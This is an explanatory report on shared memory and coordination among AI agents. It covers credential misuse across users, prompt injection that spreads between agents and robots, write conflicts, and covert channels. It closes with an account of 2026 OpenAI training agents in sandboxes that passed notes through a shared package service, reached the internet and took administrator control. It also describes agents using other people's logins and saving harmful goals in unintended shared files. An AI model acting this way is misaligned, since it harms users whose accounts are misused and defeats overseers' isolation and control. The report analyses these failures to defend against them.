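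Summaries can also make a claim look better supported than it is. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes work by Louck on how summaries, and repetition by trusted tools, give a claim authority that its source lacked. Louck's remedy ties an entry's authority to its authenticated origin, so rewording can't raise it. In the billing company's memory, a stranger's claim in a bug report would have no more authority after the planner summarized it.

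### Owner labels on credentials

The source also matters when the stored text is accurate but belongs to someone else. An agent may save a user's password so that it can log in again, and a search of pooled memory may later return that password while the agent is serving another user. So, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Credential Is It?*, studied when this leads to harm. Their experiments used AppWorld, a simulation of 99 people with accounts in various apps. They split the harm into three events:

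Pr(harm) = Pr(exposure) × Pr(use | exposure) × Pr(change | use)

Exposure means that another user's login reaches the agent's prompt. The agent may then use the login and may change the other user's account.

The researchers pooled 763 logins and gave the agent the five entries that best matched each task. Those entries included another user's login for 84.7% of the apps that the tasks required. But DeepSeek Flash used another user's login in 0 of 60 runs when the entries described earlier sessions, and in 3 of 60 when they presented the logins as facts about the current user.

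In a stress test to study the use of exposed logins, the researchers replaced the user's login for one app with a working login that belonged to someone else, so memory held only the wrong login for that app. The agent could still get the right password from a separate tool. The table shows how many of 35 runs used the other person's account under four wordings of the same login.

| Wording in memory | DeepSeek Flash | Claude Sonnet 5 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Luna | Grok 4.7 | gpt-oss-120b |
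|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record without an owner | 31 | 31 | 28 | 33 | 28 | 28 | 30 |
| Record with the owner's name at the end | 23 | 28 | 15 | 10 | 12 | 0 | 28 |
| Note about an earlier session, no owner | 9 | 20 | 12 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 18 |
| Note about an earlier session "for" a named owner | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last two rows differ only in whether the note names the owner. Across these tasks and an earlier set of 30, naming the owner cut misuse from 92 of 305 paired runs to 1. Three of the models rarely misused the login with either version of the note, so the benefit is clear only for the other four. The record wording was especially risky because it also included a statement that the agent could log in directly.

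Putting the owner's name at the start of the line cut misuse to 4 runs for DeepSeek Flash and 3 for Claude Sonnet 5, while putting it at the end of the record reduced misuse much less. A general instruction to use only the requester's credentials was also less effective, leaving misuse in 13 and 25 runs, respectively. Storing the user's own login in memory alongside the other login cut misuse to 1 and 0 runs.

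The usual measure of success missed some of the harm. So and colleagues found 29 runs in which the agent used someone else's account and still passed the official check. In one run, DeepSeek Flash bought the requested earbuds with another user's saved card and passed all nine of the task's tests.

Labels also fail when they name the wrong owner. When every entry named the requester as owner at the start of the line, the two models used the other person's login in 32 and 30 of 35 runs. The system should therefore take the owner's name from the authenticated session, as a monitor takes an agent's identity from its connection, and not from text that a model wrote. Accurate labels also reduced task completion, by three to five tasks per model when memory held only the user's own logins.

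### Instructions that spread from agent to agent

An attacker can exploit the same paths. A malicious text might contain an order and a request to repeat the text. If an agent obeys both, its output carries the text to the next agent, which may repeat it again. If the text is saved in memory, it can also reach an agent that starts work after the original message is gone.

The memory-security survey traces some of the research on how harmful inputs spread between agents. In 2024, Gu and colleagues simulated up to one million agents chatting in random pairs and showed that a harmful input could spread through the population. Cohen and colleagues later showed the same kind of spread among email assistants, where each recipient's agent forwarded the text to its own contacts without the user clicking anything.

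Claude Code, a commercial product, had a similar weakness, now fixed. In Help Net Security's *Agentic AI memory attacks spread across sessions and users* (2026), Idan Habler, a security researcher at Cisco, describes MemoryTrap, a way to compromise the product's memory. One poisoned entry could spread across sessions, users and subagents. Habler recommends recording where memory entries come from, giving them expiry dates and requiring explicit authorization.

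The survey also describes experiments in which Das and colleagues gave agents harmful goals through their system prompts rather than through outside text. The agents could write those goals into memory for a later agent to pursue, even one running on a different model. When the researchers turned off the memory tool, some agents instead used shared files, which nobody had set up for that purpose.

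The arrangement of agents affects how far influence spreads. In Wang and colleagues' discussions, a chain concentrated exposure to the hostile reply, while a tree with several branches diluted it. The gap behind clean-looking summaries was 0.140 in the chain and 0.049 in the tree, which was still clearly above zero. Hostile replies at several points in a discussion had a larger effect than one hostile reply.

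*When Prompts Control Robots* (2026) compares controlling two robots with one shared model call and with a separate call for each robot. The shared call, which was the default, read both robots' observations and chose actions for both. In this setup, text planted in one robot's observations also affected the other robot in 60% of one set of runs and 100% of another. Separate calls stopped this spread, even though the robots still shared a planner and a memory. They did not protect a robot whose own observations contained the planted text. The percentages are very uncertain because each condition had only five runs.

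Network structure could also affect the theft of private data. In *Topology Matters*, Liu, Cao and colleagues place private details in one agent's memory and have an attacking agent try to extract them over several rounds. They treat the pattern of connections between agents as a basic influence on leakage that researchers have barely measured. The billing company can't assume that removing a few connections will make its agents safe, particularly if they all still read the same memory.

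### Non-interference

A strict rule would prevent both accidents and attacks between users. Non-interference means that what one user's agents do must not change what another user's agents see. In the notation of Yang and colleagues, the rule for memory is:

R(S, v, x) = R(S⁺, v, x)

This must hold for every request x by user v and every store S⁺ that results from another user's activity. If the finance team's agent would retrieve the same entries whether or not the sales manager had ever used the system, the manager can't affect finance through memory.

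This rule, like Pandey and colleagues' rule about the scheduling assistant, applies to pairs of runs. An operator can test it by adapting Yang and colleagues' experiment, which compared the agent's results. Those results can vary by chance, so the operator can compare the retrieved entries instead and detect a violation even when the model ignores the extra text.

Full non-interference also rules out useful sharing, and Yang and colleagues say they don't want to eliminate every transfer between users. In *PiSAs* (2026), a benchmark for systems with several users, adding private and shared memory raised task completeness by 14.2 to 24.9 percentage points. But violations of the rules about who may see which information rose from 14.9–28.0% to 35.6–50.0%. Some of the improvement in completeness may come from the private memory, which doesn't require users to share anything.

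### What each form of separation gives up

Operators can limit sharing by separating the stores, filtering entries by owner, labelling their origins, or restricting who may read a combined entry.

| Arrangement | Can another user's writes change what an agent sees? | Useful sharing lost |
|---|---|---|
| Separate store for each user | No | Everything learned from other users |
| Filter by owner before the search | No, if the owners are correct | The same, unless the operator marks some entries as common |
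| Filter by owner after the search | Yes, by crowding out the user's own entries | The same, plus the entries crowded out |
| Label each entry's origin | Yes | Little, but the agent must interpret the label correctly |
| Never widen an entry's readership | Only through entries the user may read | Summaries that draw on several people's private notes |

Separate stores give the clearest protection. When So and colleagues tried 54 ways of storing and searching pooled logins, exposure ranged from 28.9% to 99.6%. Only dividing the store by user removed the exposure.

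SEAgent, the access-control system by Ji and colleagues, also separates users' histories. The researchers showed the risk of combining them by attacking SecAlign, a defence that trains a model to resist injected instructions. In a simulated smart home, they placed the owner's request to read guests' messages next to a guest's order to open the front door, and the attack remained practical. Separating the histories removes one route for such an order. The order can still enter the owner's context when the owner asks to read the guest's messages, so SEAgent also needs its information-flow rules.

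Separating memory by user prevents an agent from using a guest's earlier remark to help the owner, even if both would want it to. It also doesn't isolate agents that work for the same person from each other. The billing company's coder and reviewer could share one user's memory store, and the reviewer might then read the coder's opinion of a failing test.

Filtering entries by owner can block the same disclosures without dividing the store. The survey summarizes MemLeak, a 2026 study by Mudgal and colleagues that traced leaks between simulated users to searches that returned other users' entries. Separate stores, a filter on ownership data and a check of the returned entries could each stop those leaks.

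These remedies differ under non-interference, because filtering after a search still lets other users' entries affect what a user retrieves. If a search returns the five closest entries and the system then deletes those that belong to other users, the user's own note may rank sixth behind similar notes and never appear. So and colleagues observed a severe version when they retrieved a single entry and kept it only if a language model attributed it to the requester. Misuse by DeepSeek Flash fell from 35 to 0 of 60 runs, but memory was empty for 44 to 48 of the 60 tasks. Filtering before the search avoids this crowding but still needs reliable ownership records, since the model identified the owners of only 69% of unnamed notes, and of none when the usernames were phone numbers.

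Labels allow more sharing because the text stays available, but even a correct label doesn't restrict access to it. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* shows this.

The memory system in this 2026 paper identified the writer of every entry and traced all 50 four-step test chains back to their start. But searches by meaning returned entries outside the searcher's scope in 43.9% of 164 attempts, and anyone with the customer account's general key could fetch all of those entries by identifier. The only boundary that worked was the one between separate groups of agents, with no leaks in 80 attempts.

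Records of origin are also useful for deletion, though deleting a source erases more derived memories when summaries are long. The survey describes LinEra, a system that deletes a source together with every memory derived from it. Forgetting 1% of the conversation erased 73.0% of the derived memories when each summary covered a whole session, but 3.8% when each covered four turns. A longer summary depends on more sources, so it's more likely to include one that someone later withdraws.

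The last arrangement applies when an agent combines entries. If a new entry d draws on entries m₁ to mₙ, its readers must satisfy:

readers(d) ⊆ readers(m₁) ∩ … ∩ readers(mₙ)

If sales and finance may read one note, and finance and support may read another, only finance may read a summary of both. An agent can't make the summary public by saving it in a shared folder. Someone with authority over both notes would have to release it.

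This requires a label on every source, which an agent's environment may not provide. *Who Remembers What?* (2026) tests memory systems by planting private facts in ordinary-looking files, such as a half-finished loan application named "form.txt". The same kind of fact can be private for one user and not for another, so the system can't identify private facts by topic alone. Treating unlabelled text as private is safer, but it also keeps useful, harmless material out of shared memory.

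To prevent the finance team's wrong number, the memory entry needed a limit on where it applied. Limiting who could read it wouldn't have helped, because the 90-day definition wasn't secret and the sales manager might gladly have let finance read it. Yang and colleagues suggest storing the user, task and scope with each entry, checking the entry again before reusing it for someone else, and writing fresh code instead of copying old code. The billing company could store the definition under "sales report" and have the agent confirm it with finance before using it there. This would take up some of the time that shared memory was meant to save, but finance could correct the definition before the agent counts anyone.

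## One writer at a time

Shared memory can mislead an agent that only reads it, and when several agents also write, they can damage each other's work even if everything they read was correct at the time. Suppose the billing company adds a second coder. A setting limits each batch to 100 invoices because the server runs out of memory on larger batches. The first coder's change adds tax details that double the size of every invoice, and the second coder's change adds receipts that double it again. Each coder reads the limit as 100 and writes 50, so the later write overwrites the earlier one, which database engineers call a lost update. If the coders had worked one after the other, in either order, the limit would have ended at 25. At 50, a batch needs twice the memory the server has, and billing stops.

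Two changes can also break a program even when both are kept. The first coder renames the function `round_total` and updates every existing call to it. Meanwhile, the second coder creates a new file for a refund page that calls `round_total`. The company uses Git to store versions of its code and merge separate changes. The coders edited different lines, so Git merges their changes without reporting a conflict, and the refund page now calls the function by its old name, which no longer exists.

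*AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub* (Xu, Subramanian and Karthik, 2026) distinguishes three layers of conflict. In a textual conflict, the only kind Git detects, the edits overlap and can't be merged automatically. In a build conflict, the text merges but the program fails to compile. The renamed function would cause this in a language that checks calls before the program runs. In a semantic conflict, the program compiles but its parts rest on contradictory assumptions. For example, one coder might change a function to return cents while the other adds a page that treats the result as dollars.

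The chance of an overlap rises quickly with the number of agents. If N agents each choose one of K files independently and at random, the chance that at least two choose the same file is:

p = 1 − (1 − 1/K)(1 − 2/K) … (1 − (N − 1)/K)

With 10 agents and 100 files, this probability is 1 − (0.99 × 0.98 × … × 0.91), or about 37%. With 20 agents it is about 87%, because the number of pairs that could overlap grows from 45 to 190. *AgentRoom* (Cho and Lee, 2026) uses this formula and treats it as a lower bound, since agents working on one task tend to need the same files. But the formula doesn't measure damage. Edits to distant parts of one file often merge safely, while the renamed function broke the program without any shared file.

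### Taking turns

With fixed turns, the second coder starts only after the first has finished, so it reads 50 and writes 25. Taking turns is slower, and Subramanian, Xu and Karthik (2026) estimated by how much in *Asymmetric Repository Lineage Modeling and Verifier-Guided Coordination in Concurrent AI Coding Agents*, by replaying the histories of 97 repositories in a simulation. Handling agents' pull requests strictly one at a time added a median of 167% to the total time. Delaying only those that would touch the same files added 33%, but this requires knowing the overlaps in advance. A predictor that used only the information available when each request was opened avoided a median of 92% of the overlaps and added 65% to the time. The simulation assumed that agents wouldn't change their work in response to a delay.

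Fixed turns also give a turn to agents with nothing to do. An orchestrator can still run one agent at a time but choose which goes next, for example by skipping the reviewer until there is a change to review. This adds a decision, often another model call, to every turn, and a poor choice might bring in the release agent before the reviewer.

A single-writer rule lets the other agents keep working. The second coder becomes a read-only helper that finds out how much memory receipts need and tells the first coder, which makes both changes and sets the limit to 25. The agents can search and check in parallel, but the project advances only as fast as the writer can work, and the writer gets summaries of the helpers' findings.

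### Letting several agents write

A lock lets an agent reserve a resource. The first coder locks the setting before reading it and releases the lock after writing, so the second coder has to wait and then reads 50. A database program may hold a lock for milliseconds, but an agent can hold one for minutes while its model works out the next step. Locks can also cause deadlock. If the first coder has locked the settings file and needs the rounding program, while the second has locked the rounding program and needs the settings file, neither can continue until one releases its lock and undoes its work.

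With separate branches, each coder changes its own copy of the repository and someone merges the copies later. Nobody has to wait, but the merge may not reveal the problem. Both coders changed 100 to 50, so Git finds identical edits and accepts them without a conflict. When Git does report a conflict, whoever resolves it has to work out what each coder intended. Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) add in *CoAgent* that agents often act on live systems, such as production databases, that nobody can copy and merge.

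Another method is to retry on conflict. Both coders work freely, and before each write the software checks whether the data has changed since the agent read it. The second coder's write fails because the limit is now 50, and the coder starts again from the new value. This adds little overhead if conflicts are rare, but each conflict can discard a long stretch of work.

The last method uses documents that merge automatically, like those that people edit together online. The usual technique is the conflict-free replicated data type (CRDT), which combines insertions and deletions by fixed rules so that every copy ends up the same. No agent waits and no inserted text disappears, but the result may make no sense. If both coders delete "100" and type "50", the merged setting can read "5050".

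### Cognition's case for single-threaded writes

None of these methods coordinates the choices that agents make without stating them. Cognition objected to parallel agents in 2025 because such choices can conflict. Suppose one coding agent leaves the address line blank on an invoice when a customer's address is missing, while another rejects the invoice. Locks keep the two agents from editing the same file at once, but the finished program still treats the same customer in two ways.

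Cognition's answer is single-threaded writes, meaning that one agent makes all the changes in order. In April 2026, Yan wrote that swarms of parallel writers still saw little meaningful adoption. He added that multi-agent systems worked best when the extra agents contributed intelligence instead of actions, as Cognition's reviewers and advisers do. For larger jobs, a manager agent orchestrates several child agents. Each child presumably writes the code for its own part, so the rule here seems to mean one writer per part. Yan considers networks of agents that negotiate freely mostly a distraction.

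Yan doesn't compare one writer with several on the same tasks, so the case depends partly on whether projects with many writers have succeeded.

### Two projects with many writers

Cursor, which makes a coding tool, ran hundreds of agents at once to write a web browser from scratch. Lin, in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, describes two earlier arrangements that failed. In the first, agents of equal rank claimed tasks in a shared file protected by a lock. Some held the lock too long or failed to release it, and others changed the file without taking the lock. Even when locking worked, twenty agents produced only as much as two or three. In the second, agents worked without locks and retried when their changes conflicted. This was more robust, but the agents avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes, since no agent was responsible for the hard parts.

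The third arrangement separated planners, which explored the code and created tasks, from workers, which completed one task each and pushed the result. A judge agent decided after each cycle whether to continue. In about a week the agents wrote more than a million lines of code, with hundreds of workers pushing to one branch. Lin reports minimal conflicts but gives no count. Cursor also tried an agent that checked quality and resolved conflicts, then removed it because it created more bottlenecks than it solved.

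Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes an Anthropic project in which 16 agents, with no orchestrator, wrote a compiler that translates C code into processor instructions. Each agent claimed a task by adding a small file to the shared repository, worked on its own copy, merged in the others' changes and pushed the result. Merge conflicts were frequent, but the agents resolved them. After nearly 2,000 sessions and about $20,000 in model costs, they had a 100,000-line compiler that could build the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system.

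Earlier, the agents had divided the work by each picking a different failing test, but at first this didn't work for the kernel. Compiling the kernel was one large task, so every agent reached the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' fixes. Carlini solved this with a new test that compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC, an established C compiler, and a random remainder with the agents' compiler. If the kernel then failed, the fault lay in that remainder, and each agent could search a different set of files.

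Yan replies that such projects have a simple success criterion that a program can check, which most real software lacks. In the compiler project, the test showed the agents what work remained. It could also settle a disagreement between two versions, because a version that compiled the kernel incorrectly was wrong whoever wrote it. Carlini warns that the test must be nearly perfect, or the agents will solve the wrong problem.

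The compiler was also weaker in the qualities that the tests measured less well. The programs it compiled ran less efficiently than GCC's output, even with all of GCC's optimizations turned off. The agents often rewrote functions that already existed, so Carlini gave one agent the job of merging duplicates. Late in the project, new features kept breaking old ones until Carlini added stricter automatic checks. Chris Lattner, an experienced compiler engineer, reviewed the result and judged it competent. As quoted by Willison, in *The Claude C Compiler*, Lattner compared it to a textbook implementation. The billing company could test a rounding rule this way, but no test determines whether two new pages treat customers consistently.

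Neither project was compared with a single-writer version, so they show that many writers can succeed, not that they do better than one. The single-writer rule may also be temporary. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) predicted that models would learn through training to divide work and resolve conflicts, replacing roles fixed in advance. The agents at Cursor and Anthropic already merged one another's changes. However, training can't give an agent information that changed after the agent read it.

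### Warning agents about changes

Lyu and colleagues recorded such a case on a live computer cluster. A faulty update had left three services running a bad version. Agent A had to find and repair every affected service. Agent B had to prepare a canary release, a trial copy of a service, which would later receive a small share of real traffic. Agent A listed the affected services before the canary existed. Agent B then created the canary from the bad version, and A repaired the three services on its list. Both agents reported success, but the canary was still running the bad version. If either agent had finished before the other started, the canary would have ended up running the good version.

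The two agents never wrote to the same object, so giving each its own resources wouldn't have helped. Lyu and colleagues argue that a stronger model would have done the same, because each step was correct given what the agent had read.

Their system, CoAgent, lets agents work at the same time and warns them when something they relied on has changed. It first fixes an order, here A before B. Writes take effect immediately. If A changes something that B has already read, CoAgent adds a notice to B's context, and B decides whether the change matters and redoes only the affected steps. In the canary case, B changed one field and kept the rest of its work. Notices go only from earlier agents to later ones, so that two agents can't keep revising their work in response to each other forever.

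When an earlier agent's write arrives after a later agent's write to the same object, CoAgent undoes the later write and then applies both in order. Each tool prepares its undo step beforehand. CoAgent can't undo a payment or a sent email, so it delays those actions until every earlier agent has finished.

The researchers compared five methods on ten pairs of tasks they designed to conflict, running each method ten times on each pair. The table shows results for the canary pair and the average speed across all ten pairs.

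| Method | Time for the canary pair | Canary's final version | Average speed relative to turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turns | 50.2 s | good | 1.00 |
| No coordination | 31.8 s | bad | about 1.5 |
| Locks | 53.1 s | good | 1.04 |
| Retry on conflict | 63.7 s | good | 0.93 |
| CoAgent | 32.8 s | good | 1.4 |

Without coordination, 13% of trials ended correctly. Locks caused an average of 0.81 deadlocks per trial, because agents read widely at the start and each then needed to change something the other had locked. Retrying used 1.83 times as many tokens as taking turns, while CoAgent used 1.15 times as many. CoAgent's correctness was about 5% lower than with taking turns, because in five of 100 trials an agent notified of a change misjudged whether it mattered.

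The task pairs were designed to conflict, so the results are weak evidence about ordinary work, where retries would be rarer and take less work. CoAgent also requires every action to go through a tool that declares what it reads and writes. It doesn't give its working agents a general command line, because they could use it to change something without triggering a notice.

### Merged documents and claimed files

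*CodeCRDT* (Pugachev, 2025) tested automatic merging on six small web programs. One agent wrote an outline with marked gaps, and up to five agents then claimed and filled them in a shared document. To claim a gap, an agent wrote its name beside it, waited 50 milliseconds and checked that its name was still there. Each program had 50 parallel and 50 sequential runs with Claude Sonnet 4.5, 600 in all.

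Parallel work was 13.1% slower on average. It was 21.1% faster on a tic-tac-toe game but 39.4% slower on a program that animates algorithms. The three programs that took longer to write in parallel also grew by 82% to 189%, so much of the extra time went into writing more code. Measured per character, parallel work was faster on five of the six programs, but this measure favors parallel work, since a user who wanted a small program gains nothing from a longer one. A model that graded the code scored the parallel versions 7.7% lower on quality and 25% higher on expected running performance.

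The document never failed to merge, but an inspection of 60 runs found semantic conflicts, such as duplicate declarations and mismatched types, at a rate of roughly 5% to 10%. The paper also gives figures of 20% for simple tasks and 80% for complex ones without explaining how they fit that range, so the true rate is very uncertain.

AgentRoom, by Cho and Lee, adds explicit coordination to a shared document. Agents can claim files, see one another's claims and send messages. The system rejects a claim to a file that another agent holds, but it doesn't stop an agent from writing to a file it hasn't claimed. In the main test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 built a financial ledger of at least 15 files, and a model scored the result from 0 to 1.

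| Arrangement | Average score | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| Three roles in sequence | 0.333 | 6 |
| Two separate agents, files combined afterwards | 0.456 | 12 |
| One agent | 0.544 | 32 |
| Two agents in shared files | 0.575 | 11 |
| Shared files and a prompt to collaborate | 0.588 | 7 |
| Shared files, the prompt, and tools for claims and messages | 0.669 | 14 |

Cho and Lee conclude that coordination, rather than parallel work itself, produced the gain. The full system clearly outperformed plain parallel work (p = 0.003), but plain parallel work was easy to beat because when two separate agents had written the same file, the later version replaced the earlier one. The result is therefore weak evidence about how the system would compare with branches that Git merges. The increase from 0.588 to 0.669, which isolates the effect of the claims and messages, could be due to chance. The single agent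 also had about half the computing budget of the pairs.

Part of the benefit came from fewer runs ending early, rather than from avoiding collisions. Across three models and four tasks, 31% of single-agent runs ended after producing one skeleton file, compared with 5% of AgentRoom runs. Adding more agents lowered the ledger's average score to 0.553 with three agents and 0.489 with four.

Agents sometimes changed files without claiming them, and the runs where this happened scored slightly higher on average (0.67 against 0.58). This is only a correlation, but in some runs an agent fixed a bug in another agent's file, a fix that a strict lock would have blocked.

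### Checking changes before the write

A program can also compare proposed changes before any agent makes them. Huang (2026), in *ATM*, describes a system in which agents submit intended writes to a broker. For each programming language, an adapter identifies the functions, records or lines that a change would write and those it depends on. The broker then compares the proposal with all the others in progress:

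1. If two proposals write to the same unit, such as one function or setting, the broker blocks the direct write but saves the proposal for later.
2. If they affect a shared resource, such as a registry or a generated file, it blocks one or puts them in a queue.
3. If one depends on something that the other writes, it puts them in a queue.
4. If they change separate parts of one file, it combines them in a fixed way.
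5. If they change different files and none of the earlier conditions applies, it allows both.

A separate component, the neutral steward, makes the approved changes after checking that the file hasn't changed since the proposal. ATM therefore keeps a single writer for shared files but lets many agents propose changes to them. In the renaming example, the refund page depends on a function that the other proposal writes, so the broker would queue the two changes, whereas Git would merge them.

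This works only if the adapter reports the dependency. Huang's guarantee assumes that adapters report too many possible conflicts and never too few, and it leaves undeclared dependencies to later tests. The evidence consists mainly of 20 constructed scenarios, three archived cases of agents trying to change the same file, and a three-week trial by an outside user. Huang says this evidence shows that the method is feasible within one controlled workspace, not that it is better than the alternatives.

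### Conflicts between real pull requests

Xu and colleagues examined 33,596 pull requests that coding agents had opened in 2,807 public repositories. Of these, 79.4% were open at the same time as another agent's request in the same repository. They then had Git merge pairs of simultaneous requests. Each repository contributed at most one pair written by the same product, such as two requests from OpenAI's Codex, and one pair written by different products, such as Codex and Cursor.

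Among the testable pairs, 48 of 115 cross-agent pairs conflicted (41.7%), compared with 119 of 601 same-agent pairs (19.8%). The first report described this difference as significant. However, the two groups came mostly from different repositories, so the difference doesn't establish that agents from different companies work together badly. Repositories that attract several products may also be busier or have larger changes.

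The same three researchers, Subramanian and colleagues, later compared the 60 repositories that had both a testable cross-agent pair and a testable same-agent pair. The cross-agent pair conflicted in 26 of them and the same-agent pair in 17. In 39 repositories, both pairs conflicted or neither did, so these don't help show which kind is worse. Of the other 21, only the cross-agent pair conflicted in 15 and only the same-agent pair in 6. If the kind of pair made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur about 8% of the time (p = 0.078). That is above the usual 5% threshold, so the researchers no longer claim a cross-agent penalty. There could still be one, because 60 repositories are too few to detect a moderate difference reliably.

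A second check supports the same conclusion. Some products conflict with themselves more often than others do. From those rates alone, the researchers expected 37.4% of the cross-agent pairs to conflict, close to the 41.7% they observed.

About 42% of the conflict reports concerned whole files, where one agent had deleted a file that the other changed or both had created different versions of the same new file. In 79 of 167 conflicts, the two agents had not changed any of the same files. This can happen when their branches start from different versions of the project. The newer branch already contains other people's changes to a file, and those changes clash with the older branch's edits. The researchers could rebuild 48 of the 79 pairs from a common starting version, and all 48 then merged cleanly. Agents assigned separate files therefore also need to keep their branches up to date to avoid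 these conflicts.

Smaller changes help too. In *AgenticFlict* (2026), a dataset of agents' pull requests merged with their projects' main versions, larger requests were more likely to conflict. A test merge took a median of 0.02 seconds in Subramanian and colleagues' records, so an operator can also test every pair. But a merge that succeeds can still leave build or semantic conflicts. *CooperBench* (2026), a benchmark that gives two agents overlapping features to build, merges their work and runs the tests for both features. Tests like these could detect the missing function on the refund page.

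### What a single writer does not prevent

Having a single writer prevents agents from overwriting one another, but the writer can still act on bad advice. For example, a helper might search the billing repository, miss a monthly job that reads the table of tax exemptions, and report that nothing uses the table. If the writer then deletes the table, a lock, a retry or a merge test would not help, because no other agent was writing. The same can happen if the advice comes from contaminated shared memory.

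The writer's information can also go out of date. The canary failure can still occur when each agent is the only writer of its own resource, because agent B was the only writer of the canary. Even if one agent does all the writing for the whole system, employees and ordinary programs may change a setting after the agent reads it. Checking for changes just before each write is still useful.

The rule also concentrates permissions in the writer, which needs access to everything a helper might ask it to change. This makes a confused deputy attack through a helper more damaging, so the company still needs a monitor that checks whether each change belongs to the current task.

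Finally, the rule has to be enforced. At Cursor, some agents edited the coordination file without taking the lock, and a helper whose account has write access may likewise edit code despite the rule. The billing company can give its helpers read-only accounts and let only the writer's account push changes. It can also require the writer to confirm a helper's claim before deleting anything, for example by running its own search for the table. That check takes up the writer's time, and the writer's speed limits how fast the other agents can work.

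## Unintended channels between agents meant to work alone

Some agents should not communicate. If a company gives the same test to a hundred agents, it wants independent results, and one agent that passes its answer to the others spoils the test. Such agents usually have separate contexts and no tool for sending messages. But they may still share a package server, a build machine or a password, and anything that one agent can change and another can observe may carry a message between them.

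### The confinement problem

*A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) describes this difficulty for ordinary programs. A customer gives private data to a service program that someone else owns. The computer can stop the service from opening the customer's other files, but the service might still pass the data it received to its owner. The confinement problem is how to prevent such a leak. A leak is harder to notice than a wrong answer because the customer usually sees no sign of it.

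The service can leak data most simply through storage, such as a file that it writes and the service's owner opens later. It can also misuse a legitimate channel, such as its bill, by choosing an amount that encodes a few bits of the data. Or it can use something that nobody intended to carry information, for example by alternating between heavy and light use of the computer while the owner's program measures how fast the machine runs. Lampson reserved the term "covert channel" for this last method, though later authors also apply it to storage.

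Total isolation, which bars a confined program from calling any other program, would prevent these leaks, but it is impractical because even reading a file requires a call to the operating system. Lampson therefore proposed a weaker rule, transitivity, which lets a confined program call another program if that program is also confined, or if the customer trusts it not to leak the data or help others leak it. Few programs deserve this trust, since they would have to block every channel through themselves, and Lampson doubted that anyone could rigorously list all the channels in even a moderately complex system. If blocking a covert channel takes too many resources, the operator can limit how much information the channel carries.

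The customer in Lampson's example wants to keep data secret. The problem is slightly different for agents that should work alone, because a message between two test runs can do harm without containing any secret. A request for help is enough to make the runs' results depend on each other.

### An audit with the shared-resource matrix

*Shared Resource Matrix Methodology* (Kemmerer, 1983) gives a systematic way to look for such channels. The auditor lists every resource that more than one program can read or change, then divides each into attributes, because one program might see only a file's size and another only whether the file is locked. The attributes form the rows of a table, and the system's operations, such as opening or locking a file, form the columns. The auditor writes R where an operation reads an attribute and M where it modifies it.

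A row with both an M and an R is a possible storage channel if four conditions hold:

1. The sender and the receiver both have access to the attribute.
2. The sender can make it change.
3. The receiver can detect the change.
4. The two have some way to begin communicating and keep their steps in order.

The matrix helps with the first three, but the fourth takes imagination. A timing channel is similar, except that the sender changes how long something takes and the receiver needs a clock. The auditor can ignore any channel between programs that are already allowed to communicate directly.

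The table below adapts the method to the billing company. It has one column per agent instead of per operation, because everything an agent reads enters its context and can affect anything it does later. I assume that the coder, the reviewer and the release agent share one package service and one build machine.

| Shared attribute | Planner | Coder | Reviewer | Release agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
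| Task descriptions | R, M | R | | R |
| Changed lines of code | R | R, M | R | R |
| Notes saved with each version of the code | R | R, M | R | R, M |
| Review comments | R | R | R, M | R |
| Files in the package service | | R, M | R, M | R, M |
| Names of jobs on the build machine | | R, M | R, M | R, M |
| Waiting time for the build machine | | R, M | R, M | R, M |
| Records in the staging database | | R, M | | R, M |

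The company approves of some of this traffic, since the reviewer has to read the changed lines and the coder has to read the review. But it also wants the reviewer to judge the code without seeing the coder's opinions, and the table shows several ways those opinions could reach the reviewer. The coder could use the note saved with its code, a file in the package service or the name of a job to say that the failing test is irrelevant. It may do this just to leave itself a reminder, without trying to influence the reviewer.

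Kemmerer adds a step for indirect channels. If the reviewer reads something that the coder changed, the reviewer's column also gets an R for everything the coder read. At the billing company, repeating this step puts an R in every empty cell. For example, a stranger's bug report can shape the planner's task, which shapes the coder's changes, which the reviewer reads. The company can't remove all such influence while the agents work on one product, so it has to decide which channels matter most. Kemmerer suggests estimating how many bits per second each channel can carry, then blocking it, adding noise to it or ignoring it.

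Channels that carry whole sentences should come first, which suggests these repairs:

- The harness gives the reviewer the code without the saved notes.
- Agents can install packages but can't add files to the package service. Each agent has its own credential and its own copy of the stored packages.
- The orchestrator names jobs by number, and each agent sees only its own.
- The harness rebuilds the staging database before the release agent uses it.
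- The company accepts the small amount of information that waiting times can carry, or pays for separate build machines.

The method raises confidence that an auditor has found every channel but doesn't guarantee that they have. Kemmerer warns that a matrix based on a written description will miss channels that appear only in the finished software. If the package service's manual describes it as a place to download software, the auditor may leave out the M. The auditor could catch the mistake by using an agent's real account to try to add a file.

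### Notes in OpenAI's package service

In 2026, a package service connected OpenAI agents that were supposed to be separate. According to OpenAI's technical report from that August, each training or test run had its own sandbox, and many runs were supposed to have no internet access. They installed software through an internally hosted package service, which could reach the internet to fetch packages, and many of them shared one credential for it. This arrangement was unsafe under Lampson's transitivity rule because the confined runs depended on a program that was neither confined nor able to block every channel through itself.

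On May 12, an agent in a training run needed a file that it couldn't reach, so it left a note in the package service asking other agents to upload the file. Other agents began finding such notes the next day and added their own. The shared credential let them write to the service, so they didn't have to break into anything. By late May, agents were also using the service to reach the internet, and on June 26 they gained administrator control of it.

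The agents' heavy use of the service brought it down on July 4. OpenAI took it offline, removed the shared credential from new runs and switched to a rebuilt copy, which erased the agents' notes. Testing resumed on July 7, and by the next day agents had found another way to leave messages. The repair had removed one way of writing to the service, but separate runs could still read and change shared data.

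Many of the new runs belonged to ExploitGym, a test of whether agents can find and exploit flaws in software. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) give the best account of the scale in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They work at METR and Redwood Research, which study risks from AI. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. Roughly 1,200 of them used the main message board between July 8 and July 13, and they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

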